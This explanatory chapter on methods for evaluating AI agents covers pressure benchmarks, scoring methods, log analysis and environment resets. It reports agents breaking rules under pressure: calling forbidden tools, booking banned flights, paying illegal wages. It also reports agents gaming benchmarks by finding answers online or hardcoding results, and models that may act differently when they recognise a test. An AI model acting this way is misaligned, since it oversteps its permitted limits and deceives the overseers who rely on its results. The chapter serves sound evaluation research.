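In the basic experiment, the tester runs the shop task many times with the owner's message and many times without it, keeping the unlisted bakery available in every run. If the agent uses the bakery in 2 of 20 runs without the message and 9 of 20 runs with it, the message appears to have raised the violation rate from 10% to 45%. A tester who ran only the pressured version might blame the message for all nine violations. Vending-Bench Arena's counts of broken price agreements have no matching runs without pressure, so we can't tell from them how much pressure contributed.

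Testers need to take care to remove only the pressure. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour, pairs every pressured task with a clean version that drops the pressing message, quota or altered database entry but keeps the original objective. The tester should run the same model on both versions in the same way. The benchmark also records which facts in the environment the agent has seen and which of its attempted actions took effect. In the shop, an agent that orders from an unlisted supplier has knowingly broken the rule if it read the list of approved suppliers, but has only been careless if it never opened it. An order to the unlisted bakery still counts as an attempt if the bakery's order form crashes.

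### Twelve messages and a tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios in which an agent has an approved tool and a forbidden tool for the same task. The forbidden tools simulate dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (such as an AI system copying itself). The instructions identify the forbidden tool and include a warning about the harm it would do. The approved tool always returns an error, and the harness adds a message that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in the agent's call.

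Each scenario comes with six kinds of pressure:

- time, such as an approaching deadline
- money, such as falling revenue
- resource deprivation, such as a shortage of computing power
- self-preservation, such as talk of replacing the agent
- power-seeking, such as an offer of more authority
- weak oversight, such as a low chance of anyone noticing a violation

Each run uses one kind of pressure. The agent first gets up to 12 turns with only the task message. The harness then sends up to 12 messages of increasing intensity, each followed by up to 12 more turns. Deadlines in the time-pressure messages range from more than six months away to less than an hour. The senders also become more senior, from automated systems to executives or board members. The run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

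The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model called the forbidden tool. In the last column, the tool has a harmless-sounding name but the same function and warnings.

| Model | Task message only | With up to 12 pressure messages | With pressure and a harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
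| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

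Every model broke the rule more often in the pressured runs. But those runs also lasted up to 156 turns instead of 12, and a single forbidden call at any point counts as a violation. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of calling the forbidden tool in each of the 13 stages, whatever the messages contained, it would call it at least once in 1 − 0.953¹³ = 46.5% of runs. The measured rate was 46.1%, so the extra opportunities alone could produce a rise of that size.

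The timing of the violations suggests that the messages had an effect. If the chance of a violation were the same at every stage, only about a tenth of GPT-4o's violations would follow the first message, but 22% did. However, the first message is the mildest of the twelve, and just 4% followed the second. The six kinds of pressure also had very similar effects, with average violation rates between 42.8% and 49.0%. Perhaps any reminder that the task is unfinished would push an agent towards the only tool that works. A tester could check this by sending twelve neutral messages, such as "please continue", from the same senders and allowing the same number of turns. Sehwag and colleagues' baseline has no follow-up messages, so it can't be used to check this.

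### A train that arrives too late

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, study pressure that builds up during a task. They define "agentic pressure" as the tension that arises when an agent runs out of permitted ways to reach its goal while the consequences of failing become more serious. They distinguish it from threatening language in a prompt because it depends on what has already happened in the run. Its sources include shortages of time or money, tools that keep failing and users who stress the stakes.

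In one example, the agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 and may not book a flight. It searches the railway timetables and finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late. After several more searches, it confirms that no permitted route meets the deadline. When the user has stressed the urgency, the agent writes that it must put arriving on time first and books a flight "as an exception". When the user has not, the agent again finds no permitted route but declines the request. The lack of a permitted route alone did not make the agent break the rule here, though two runs are only an illustration.

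The main experiment adapts 1,000 tasks involving travel planning, websites, software tools and medical advice, and runs each under low and high pressure. Jiang and Tang measure rule-following as the average share of applicable rules the agent follows at each step. They count a run as successful if the agent reaches the goal, even by breaking a rule, or gives a justified refusal when the task is impossible.

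| Model | Rules followed, low to high pressure | Goal success, low to high pressure | Rationalisation score (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 to 0.322 | 0.131 to 0.092 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 to 0.328 | 0.122 to 0.116 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.431 to 0.397 | 0.481 to 0.500 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 to 0.468 | 0.663 to 0.585 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 to 0.545 | 0.609 to 0.690 | 4.6 |

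All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents give up safety for success, and GPT-4o's results fit that account, since it also succeeded more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest fall in rule-following but succeeded less often, so some of its lapses may be due to poorer work overall. GPT-4o's rise in success is also hard to interpret, because the success score counts both reaching a goal by breaking rules and properly refusing an impossible task.

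Jiang and Tang's explanation is that stronger models use their reasoning to justify violations. GPT-4o scored each agent's written reasoning from 0 for a firm refusal to 5 for an argument that the goal outweighs the rule. Its scores matched the majority of three human annotators on 92.3% of 300 sampled runs, so it seems to recognise such arguments reliably. But the arguments may not cause the violations. Llama 3 70B scored 3.5, yet its rule-following hardly fell, and a model that writes better will produce a more polished excuse whatever led to its decision. Jiang and Tang also cite research showing that a model's explanations need not reflect how it reached a decision.

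Jiang and Tang also tested two ways to reduce violations under pressure. Asking GPT-4o to review its plan for violations before acting did not help. Its rule-following fell by 0.180 under pressure, compared with 0.166 without the review, a difference small enough to be noise. Shielding the part of the agent that makes decisions from urgent messages and failing tools reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 0.224 to 0.125, but GPT-4o's only from 0.166 to 0.146. They take this as confirmation that exposure to pressure causes the violations. But most of GPT-4o's fall remained, so either something else also contributed or the shielding didn't work well.

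### Targets that rise every ten periods

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, follow agents over a longer time. The dynamic part of their benchmark, EconSafeBench, runs an agent for 30 periods with memory that carries over between periods. The performance target becomes harder after periods 10 and 20, while in a matching control run it stays at its starting level. Each model ran with three seeds.

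In one scenario, the agent manages an investment fund and must not put too much money into a single risky asset. In another, it sets wages and must not go below the legal minimum of 2,320 yuan a month. By the last ten periods, the cost target is 2,200 yuan, which no lawful wage can meet.

All eight models kept both rules for the first ten periods, and none broke them in the control runs. The table shows how often they broke the rules later, as a share of their actions.

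| Model | Fund, periods 11–20 | Fund, periods 21–30 | Wages, periods 11–20 | Wages, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 93.3% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 96.7% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90% | 76.7% | 0% | 70% |
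| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the investment limit in nearly every later decision but never paid an illegal wage. A model that follows one rule under pressure may therefore break another. In a third scenario, about pricing on a delivery platform, raising the target had almost no effect on any model.

Ling and colleagues stress that compliance collapsed suddenly, so a company that watches for a slow rise in violations would notice too late. Much of the suddenness comes from the experiment's design, because the target itself jumps. Harder targets also did not always lead to more violations. Qwen3-Max's violation rate in the fund scenario fell from 100% to 60% when the target rose again. The rates also leave out periods in which the agent took no action, so an agent that declined to trade nine times and broke the limit once would have a rate of 100%.

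The benchmark also has 828 separate cases without memory, in which Ling and colleagues vary the source of the pressure. Given only a return target, GPT-5.4-mini exceeded the investment limit in 92% of its actions and Qwen2.5-7B in 94%. When the user asked outright for a trade above the limit, no model made one. The pattern was reversed for the minimum wage, where Qwen3-Max set an illegal wage in 2% of its actions when pursuing a cost target and in 98% when the user requested one. A test that uses only explicit requests, or only targets, would miss one of these failures.

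### Pressure or a dead end

Ling and colleagues conclude that sustained pressure causes the violations, but their later targets both require more of the agent and can't be met within the rules. In the control runs, a lawful decision is enough to meet the target. The agents might have broken the rules in the later periods because there was no other way to meet the targets, regardless of how they were worded.

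Separating the effect of an urgent message from the effect of a deadline that can't be met within the rules requires four versions of the task. In the shop example, the owner's message is either urgent or calm, and the approved bakery either can or can't deliver by noon. Existing results can be grouped by the same two factors.

| | A permitted way works | No permitted way works |
|---|---|---|
| Less pressure | Ling and colleagues, fund and wages at the starting targets: no violations | Sehwag and colleagues, task message only: 18.6%. Jiang and Tang, calm trip to Tokyo: refusal |
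| More pressure | Ling and colleagues, wages in periods 11–20: no violations | Sehwag and colleagues, pressure messages: 46.9%. Jiang and Tang, urgent trip: flight booked. Ling and colleagues, wages in periods 21–30: 43.8% |

Ling and colleagues describe only the final wage target as lying below the legal minimum, so the target in periods 11 to 20 could presumably still be met lawfully. If so, the harder target alone did not lead any of the eight models to break the rule. The violations came when no lawful wage could meet the target. This is only one scenario, but it suggests that having no permitted way to meet a target may matter more than pressure that leaves one open. The comparisons in the right-hand column suggest that pressure makes rule-breaking worse once the agent has no permitted option, although longer runs make Sehwag and colleagues' figures harder to interpret.

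An impossible task can be a legitimate test, because managers do set targets that nobody can meet honestly, and the agent can refuse or report the problem. But a refusal has to count as a proper ending. In PropensityBench, an agent that gives up receives the next, more insistent message. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the pressure levels. A tester could instead end the run when the agent gives up and record a refusal, or add a manager who replies that the task can wait. If violations then become rare, the original rate mostly measured what agents do when refusing doesn't end the task.

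### A rule with exceptions

The agent may also think the rule is negotiable. Senior managers can often grant exceptions to workplace rules. In PropensityBench, the senders become more senior as the messages become more urgent, so an agent might infer that someone with the authority to waive the rule wants the agent to go ahead. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases. They probably understood the rule, then, but an agent can know a rule and still think an emergency overrides it.

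Sometimes a person might agree with an agent's decision to break a rule. In one of Jiang and Tang's medical cases, a patient in an isolated place is getting worse, and the agent overrides a lock on a device because saving a life seems more important than the security rule. Counting this the same way as an illegal wage assumes that the rule should hold in every emergency. The designers need to decide whether it should before the run, and tell the agent.

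*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) controls for permission more carefully. A manager presses an agent to reach more people, but no message lifts a rule, grants permission or names a group outside the permitted audience. If the agent asks for clarification, it gets one of five fixed replies, none granting permission. But the most forceful message includes "Use what's in the system and do what you can", which an agent might read as permission to use any contact it finds there.

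A stricter control could state in half of the shop's pressured runs that nobody, including the owner, may waive the supplier list, even in an emergency. If the agent stops using the unlisted bakery in those runs, it had probably treated the original rule as negotiable. The tester should also vary the sender's rank separately from the urgency, for example by including urgent requests from junior employees and relaxed ones from directors.

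### A part in a story

Language models learn from fiction as well as from instructions, so a model may treat a scenario full of looming bankruptcies and angry executives as a thriller and continue it with what a desperate employee would do. A tester would then learn something about how the model completes dramatic texts, but less about how it would handle an ordinary purchase order.

To test whether role-playing explains the violations, a tester can change the story while keeping the choice and the incentives the same. In one version, the shop might learn of the noon deadline from a dry entry in the order system, and in another from a pleading owner. The tester can also replace named characters with plain job titles. If the violation rate falls sharply when the dramatic details are removed, the story accounted for much of the rule-breaking. If the rate stays the same, role-playing is a weaker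 explanation.

PropensityBench gives a little evidence that models don't choose the forbidden tool because they are playing a villain. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised violations for every model, on average from 46.9% to 64.2%, whereas a model playing a villain should find a sinister name more attractive. But the sinister names may also have revealed that the scenario was a safety test.

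### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can raise or lower its violation rate. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better than usual, while one that thinks the scenario isn't real may break a rule because it believes nobody will be harmed.

An agent's awareness that it is being tested is a bigger problem for conclusions about conduct than for conclusions about ability. Kapoor and colleagues' agent published an app, which proves it was able to do so whether or not it knew of the test. A failure is less conclusive, because a model may hide what it can do. For conduct, even a perfect result is open to doubt. An agent that recognises 100 tests and follows the supplier rule in all of them may do so because it is being tested, so the results may not show how it behaves in ordinary work.

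Agents sometimes know they are being tested, as those in Andon Labs' July 2026 competition knew they were in a simulation. The 2025 results from PropensityBench are more ambiguous. One forbidden tool was called `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access`, and its harmless-sounding version was `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. With the harmless names, o4-mini's violation rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Sehwag and colleagues think the models rely on alarming words instead of reasoning about consequences, which would explain the rise. But a company is unlikely to give an everyday tool the first name, so the model may also have suspected a test when it saw that name. Both explanations predict more violations with the harmless names.

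A tester could separate the two explanations by keeping the harmless tool name and adding some other sign of a test, such as an obviously invented company. If violations fall again, recognizing the test probably matters. If only the tool's name makes a difference, Sehwag and colleagues' explanation looks more likely.

PropensityBench has a type of pressure called "evaluation awareness", but the label is misleading because the messages test how an agent responds to a claim of weak oversight. They tell the agent that few people check its work, or that its chance of being caught is as low as 0.01%. These messages produced GPT-4o's highest violation rate among the six kinds of pressure (55.2%) and o3's lowest (8.5%). The difference may reflect the models' conduct, but it would be odd for a manager to announce that misconduct will almost certainly go unnoticed, and some models may treat the message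 as suspicious.

A more general control is to build realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same task, with the same rule, reward and permitted options. After the runs, a separate copy of the model can read each log, with the final decision removed, and estimate how likely it is to come from a test. Asking the agent during the run could make it suspect a test. If the realistic version looks less like a test but produces the same violation rate, the result is unlikely to be explained by the agent recognising the test. If the rates differ, neither can be assumed to match the agent's behaviour in real work.

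Searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about a test takes less work but is less reliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it or mention one without changing its decision. Runs with such remarks may also involve stranger scenarios, so comparing their violation rates with those of other runs would mix the effect of recognition with that of the scenario.

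## Scoring a run that has no answer key

To count broken rules, a tester needs one fact from each run, such as whether the agent bought bread from the unlisted bakery. Judging how well an agent ran the shop for a year is harder, because there is no answer key. Testers use four main methods, often together.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a quantity | A figure from the environment, such as money or distance | A number | The number rises for reasons unrelated to the ability |
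| Checking changes | The agent's changes to the environment | Pass or fail | A good solution fails because nobody foresaw it |
| Rubric and judge | The agent's work and a list of criteria | Points | The judge makes mistakes or prefers a certain style |
| Log analysis | The full record of the run | Labels, counts and explanations | The log is incomplete, or the reader overlooks something |

### Money, distance and other quantities

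Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench score a run by the money left at the end. This score is easy to understand and requires no judge, but the tester still has to decide when to measure it and what to compare it with.

In RealtimeBench, Pan and colleagues use this formula:

score = 100 × min(peak progress / reference target, 1)

Peak progress is the furthest the agent got during the run. The target is 85 pieces of food in Snake, 260 lines in Tetris and 25 pipes in Bird. In Snake, an agent that eats 17 pieces scores 20, and one that eats 85 or more scores 100. Pan and colleagues scored progress instead of pass or fail because some of the games have no natural end and agents finish the others so rarely that nearly every agent would score zero.

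The peak is a sensible measure in Snake, since a collision ends the game but doesn't undo what the snake has eaten. It can be misleading in a business. Suppose three agents each run the invented shop for one year with a target of $10,000, and the tester records the bank balance at the end of each quarter.

| Agent | Balance after each quarter | Peak score | Final score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
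| A | $2,000, $9,000, $4,000, $1,000 | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| B | $1,000, $2,000, $4,000, $7,000 | 70 | 70 | 35 |
| C | $5,000, $6,000, $6,000, $5,000 | 60 | 50 | 55 |

Each agent wins under one of the rules. Agent A wins on peak score even though it later lost almost everything. An owner who plans to sell the shop in January would probably choose B, while one who needs cash throughout the year might prefer C. A tester who picks the rule after seeing the balances can make any of the three win.

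The targets also affect the ranking. Ten points correspond to two and a half pipes in Bird but 26 lines in Tetris, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their common scale doesn't make the games equally difficult. The two best models, StartLux 27B and Clef 27B, averaged 16.62 and 16.34 over the six games. Clef scored much higher in Bird, 36.80 against 9.20, so if the target there were 20 pipes instead of 25, Clef would lead by about 17.9 to 17.0, provided none of the two models' games reached the cap. It therefore makes sense to report the original units as well. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's live score of 0.12 in Snake equals one piece of food in ten games.

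### Checking what the agent changed

A tester can also look at what the agent changed and ignore how it got there. In Gaia2, the simulated smartphone, Froger and colleagues distinguish actions that only read information from actions that change something, such as sending a message or moving an appointment. For each task, human annotators write down the smallest set of changes that would fulfil the request, and which changes have to come before others. The verifier, a program that compares the agent's changes with this solution, makes four checks:

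- Consistency: the agent used the same tools as the annotators, the same number of times and with matching details. The program compares fixed details such as identification numbers exactly, and a language model judges free text such as the wording of a message.
- Causality: each change came after the changes it depends on.
- Timing: the agent acted within the permitted time window.
- Completeness: the agent made every change in the annotators' solution.

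In the shop, the agent could read the stock file once or fifty times and order the bread before or after the tea, but it would have to send the right order to the right supplier in time.

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had already labelled. It agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language-model judge working alone. The judge mostly erred by passing too many runs. Only 53% of the runs it passed were real successes, compared with 99% for the verifier. The published rates imply that about 31% of the 450 runs had succeeded, and that the judge would have reported a success rate of about 48% and the verifier about 30%.

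This accuracy comes from having part of an answer key. The annotators decide in advance which changes count as success, but not how the agent must make them. That works for moving an appointment, where only one or two outcomes are acceptable, but it wouldn't work for a year of running the shop, where far too many outcomes are acceptable to list.

Testers can reuse partial keys when they modify a scenario. Froger and colleagues added random tool failures and spam to some scenarios, and in others replaced the apps with sub-agents that the main agent had to instruct. The required changes stayed the same, so the annotators didn't have to write new solutions.

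The method can also mark good work as a failure. An agent that orders 28 boxes of tea in two lots of 14 stocks the shelves as well as one that places a single order, but it would presumably fail the consistency check because it uses the order form twice. And because the verifier doesn't count reading, it would not penalise an agent for looking through private messages unrelated to the task. A tester who cares about privacy would have to count some reading as an action.

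### Rubrics and model judges

When an agent produces a game or a report, the tester can list criteria for a good result and have a judge award points for meeting them. For *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers, developers and other AI practitioners wrote 138 tasks, each with a rubric. The tasks form 32 scenarios of up to five, and within a scenario each task builds on the one before. In one scenario, the agent builds a browser version of Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The agent starts with the empty board and later adds turns, replay and saved games.

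A program opens the finished game in an isolated environment, clicks on it as a player would, and takes screenshots and recordings. Claude Sonnet 4 grades the code and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the images, each out of ten, and the task's score is the average. A script can instead grade criteria that have a definite answer.

If the agent scores below six, a simulated user (Claude Sonnet 4 again) tells it which criteria it failed and why, and the agent tries again. GPT-5.2's pass rate was 28.1% with at most one round of feedback and 53.1% with at most two, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 9.4%. These rates partly measure how well an agent uses feedback on each grading criterion, which real customers seldom provide. The same model also writes the feedback and grades the code, so an agent that follows the feedback may also be learning what that model scores highly.

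Li and colleagues compared their model judges with four human experts on 50 tasks. The chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between the experts' scores and the models' was 0.93 out of 1. Experts also rated the simulated user's explanations 4.69 out of 5 for consistency with what human experts had written about the same failures.

High overall agreement doesn't rule out serious mistakes on single tasks. For the first Gomoku task, the rubric requires a centred board 640 pixels wide, give or take four. Claude gave the agent's page 2 out of 10 because the board was off-centre and only 600 pixels wide. Gemini gave the same page 8 and wrote that the board's size and position were correct. One of these scores must be badly wrong, but it still counts for half of the average of 5, which is just below the pass mark. A script could have measured the board, so model judges are more useful for questions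 a script can't answer, such as whether the page looks professional.

### An adjudicator without standard answers

*Crisis-Bench* (Lin, Ran and colleagues, 2026) relies much more heavily on a judge. An agent manages a company's public relations through a seven-day crisis, in one of 80 storylines across eight industries. In one storyline, the public learns that a painkiller has been linked to 47 overdose deaths. The agent also knows that 34% of long-term patients in the company's trials showed signs of dependency, although the company had reported 8%. Each day brings a new event, such as a leak or a protest. The agent then issues a statement, and it can reveal secrets, recall products or dismiss executives.

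The adjudicator, GPT-5-mini, sees only what the public knows. It rates each statement from 0 to 10 for accountability, transparency, empathy and cost, meaning how much the company commits to pay. It also rates the severity of the crisis and the strength of the public evidence from 0 to 1. It has detailed scoring standards but no model answers. A formula then turns the ratings into a change in a simulated share price:

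change = −1.4 × (10^severity − 1) + 1.2 × change in trust − 1.75 × (10^(cost/10) − 1) + 10 × severity × ln((1 + transparency) / 10)

Trust rises with accountability and empathy, and falls when the company denies responsibility despite strong evidence. The price starts at $100.

Small differences in the ratings can change the result a lot. Raising severity from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the result by 2.3 points through the first term alone. The twelve tested models' average severity ratings on the final day were all between 0.884 and 0.914. If the adjudicator were slightly more lenient towards one model's style, that bias could easily be as large as the real differences between models.

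Which model wins also depends on the formula. GPT-5-mini earned the most public trust, 74.2 against 68.7 for GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 finished with the higher share price, $68.44 against $64.21. Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini pays too much to please the public. The ratings support that conclusion only because of the weight they chose to give cost. They present the share price as a stand-in for reputation, not a financial forecast, so market data can't show whether the weights are right.

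They also stretch each daily change exponentially to spread the models further apart, and write that this leaves the ranking unchanged. That is true for a single day, but stretching the changes before adding them up over seven days can reorder the totals, because it changes how much one extreme day counts against several moderate ones.

Lin and colleagues describe no comparison between the adjudicator's ratings and people's, so it is unknown whether real customers would find the same statements sincere. GPT-5-mini was both adjudicator and contestant, and it gave its own statements the highest ratings for accountability and empathy. Its statements may have been the best, or it may rate text that resembles its own more highly. Rerunning the ratings with another model, or asking people to rate a sample, would help to show which.

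The adjudicator can't tell an honest statement from a convincing lie until a leak exposes the lie. Lin and colleagues intended this, since the public couldn't tell either. But a high share price may mean only that a false statement went undetected for a week.

A similar test, *BrandEval* (Gan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), had three models grade written analyses of product crises and did compare 300 of the grades with human ones. On a ten-point scale, the three models' average grade differed from the human grade by a mean of 1.08 points. The correlation was 0.64, so the models' grades account for about 41% of the variation in the human grades. Averaging over the benchmark's 1,000 scenarios evens out random errors, but not a bias that all three models share, such as one toward long and thorough reports.

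Gan and colleagues also had agents respond to simulated customers and competitors for 20 rounds, and measured the brand's final reputation, how much it fluctuated and how fast it recovered. Good written analyses were associated with some of the better final results but did not reliably predict fluctuation or slow recovery, so an agent that can explain how to handle a crisis may still handle one badly.

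### Reading the log

A balance, a set of changes and a finished product all leave out most of what the agent did. In the App Store experiment, for example, the invented phone number was found only in the log. Logs are often too long for people to read in full, so testers increasingly use language models to search them.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. They then used a search tool based on language models to examine 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks, which cover web research, scientific programming and reproducing published studies. They searched for instruction violations, failed tool calls, recovery from errors, attempts to check results, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts.

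In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online. Others wrote plausible results directly into their code so that it would pass the tests. In logs from another benchmark, which simulates an airline's customer service, some agents paid for flights with the wrong credit card. Many benchmarks give such an agent the same zero as one that declines to answer, though the two outcomes would be very different for a customer.

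The logs also revealed faults in the tests. One harness for the airline benchmark contained examples taken from the benchmark itself, and Kapoor and colleagues had to discard all the results they had paid to generate with it. The web research benchmark tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes scored zero because it found the right answer but withheld it, unsure whether the evidence was sufficient.

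Agents that checked their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't show that checking caused the success, because an agent that never got its program to start has nothing to check.

Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which can reveal false alarms but not how many shortcuts the search missed. Estimating that number would require reading a random sample of the unflagged logs. The eight cases of agents finding the answers are therefore a minimum.

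### What one long run looks like in labels

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, present *Transect*, a tool for studying single runs that are too long to read. It places everything that happened on one timeline. Some of its scanners only extract recorded facts, such as token use, messages from people and the moments when the harness shortened the agent's context. Others use a language model to label what the agent was doing. Each label links to the place in the log it describes, so a reader can check it.

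Pilditch and colleagues tried it on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The main agent launched sub-agents 79 times, and they generated 89% of the roughly 13 million tokens. The judge labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. Writing and reviewing the manuscript took up about three quarters of the tokens used for new work. In the agent's paper, 18 of the 46 references did not match any entry in three public databases, compared with 4 of 69 in a paper by human researchers on the same question. A reference without a match may still be real, but it is worth checking.

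The finding about hypotheses is less certain than the token counts. Each output gets a single main label, so an idea that came up while the agent was fixing a program would be labelled as debugging. The labels also cover only the main agent's outputs, although the sub-agents did most of the writing and may have had their own ideas. Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

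The judge, also Claude Opus 4.7, labelled every output five times and gave the same label all five times in 81.7% of cases. Pilditch and colleagues state that such agreement does not make a label correct, and a model can misapply a category the same way every time. Only a comparison with labels from human experts could show whether the judge's labels are correct, and the team has not yet made one for this run.

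*Transect* can also trace files that one part of the system wrote and another part opened. It recorded 922 such cases in this run, 346 of them between two sub-agents. But an agent can open a review without acting on it, so the reader still has to check the later edits to see whether the agent fixed the problems.

### Whether the run reached the hard part

Evaluators can also use logs to check whether a failed run reached the point where the agent needed the ability under test, which they usually can't tell from a score. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks that Kapoor and colleagues analysed, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser, a missing file or unavailable software.

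Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs and meets an obstacle in 28 of the 70 failures. If the obstacle stopped the agent in all 28 before the hard part began, those runs contain no information about the ability being tested, and the success rate is 30 out of 72, or 42%. If the agent got past every obstacle and still failed, the rate is 30%. Someone has to read the 28 logs to find out which rate is closer to the truth.

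The same problem affects tests of conduct, where a weak agent can look obedient because it rarely gets far enough to break the rules. If an agent uses the unlisted bakery in three of 20 runs of the shop under pressure, its violation rate is 15%. But if it got stuck in its mailbox in eight of those runs and never had to choose a bakery, it broke the rule in three of the 12 runs in which it had the chance, or 25%.

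Testers can define the decisive moment before the first run, for example as the point when the agent reads that the approved bakery will be late. They can then report how many runs reached that moment and what happened in those runs. The runs that get that far may be unusually good, so their outcomes may not be typical. Reporting both at least lets readers see how many runs the result is based on.

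### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators have to decide how to treat runs in which the agent cheats, and their choice can greatly change the result. In METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

The range is wide because success falls slowly with task length, so a moderate change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way. Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task ten times, succeeds honestly in three runs, cheats in three and fails in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% (three out of seven) if the cheating runs are excluded, and 60% if cheating counts as success. On a METR-style curve with a slope of 0.58, the value fitted to Claude Opus 4.5, these rates give horizons of about 4.6, 12 and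 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's curve may have a different slope, and METR fits many tasks at once, but the effect is the same.

None of the three rules directly measures what the agent can do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a company that could not use the result, but it underestimates an agent that took a shortcut on a task it could have done properly. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the agent would have done about as well in them as in the others, which is doubtful if it mostly cheats when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures how often the agent satisfies the scoring program. Someone worried about agents that deceive their overseers might want that number, but it is a poor measure of how long a task the agent can really complete.

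The two higher values are also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Only the 11.3-hour value is within the range that the tasks cover well, but that doesn't mean its counting method is the right one.

The score also depends on what counts as cheating. Reading an answer file that the tester left in the environment by mistake is fairly clearly cheating, and so is extracting hidden answers through repeated submissions. Using a published solution to part of a problem may be cheating in an exam but good practice in a job. Testers should define cheating in the agent's instructions and publish the result under each rule. They also need to read the logs closely, because any cheating they miss counts as success under all three rules.

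## What a reset restores and what it leaves behind

A success rate over twenty runs measures performance on a single task only if all twenty started from the same state. The short restocking test is easy to reset, but a year of running the shop changes much more, and anything the tester fails to restore carries over into the next run.

| What has to return | What can go wrong in the shop if it doesn't |
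|---|---|
| Files and databases | The shelves hold 12 boxes of tea again, but the records still show last year's orders |
| Running programs | The till keeps an old price in memory after the tester has restored the price list |
| Random-number state | Different customers arrive although the seed is the same |
| Clocks | A discount has already expired on the first day |
| Credentials | The agent changed a password, and the old one no longer works |
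| Other agents | A supplier remembers the last negotiation |
| The agent's memory | Notes from the last run reveal which bakery delivers late |
| Outside accounts | A real wholesaler has already received the order |

A reset also has to keep the parts of the environment consistent with one another. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes an agent that tries out several database designs from a running Python program. If the tester restores only the database, the program still has outdated information about it in memory. If the tester copies only the program, both copies use the same database, and changes made by one affect the other. The same problem arises with outside services. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a report about it on the local machine. Restoring the machine removes the report but leaves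 the corrections in the database.

A reset shouldn't always restore credentials. If the owner has withdrawn the agent's access to the bank account since the tester saved the shop, loading the saved shop must not bring that access back. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, therefore rechecks permissions when it starts a copy from a saved state and removes any that have expired or been revoked.

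Whether to reset the agent's memory along with the environment depends on what the tester wants to know. *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) deliberately rewinds the environment but lets the agent keep its notes on what went wrong. The trained agent solved 58.8% of Minesweeper games without rewinding and 95.3% with up to three attempts guided by such notes. A tester who restores the board but overlooks the notes file may measure something closer to the agent's ability to solve a game using notes from earlier attempts, while reporting it as the ability to solve one without rewinding.

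### Three ways back to an earlier state

The simplest way to reset the environment is to restart the simulator with the same seed, so that it generates the same shelves, weather and customers as before. This takes almost no storage, but it works only if every random choice depends on the seed and the software version stays the same. It also restores only the start of the run. To reach 1 October, the tester would have to run the shop through the previous nine months again.

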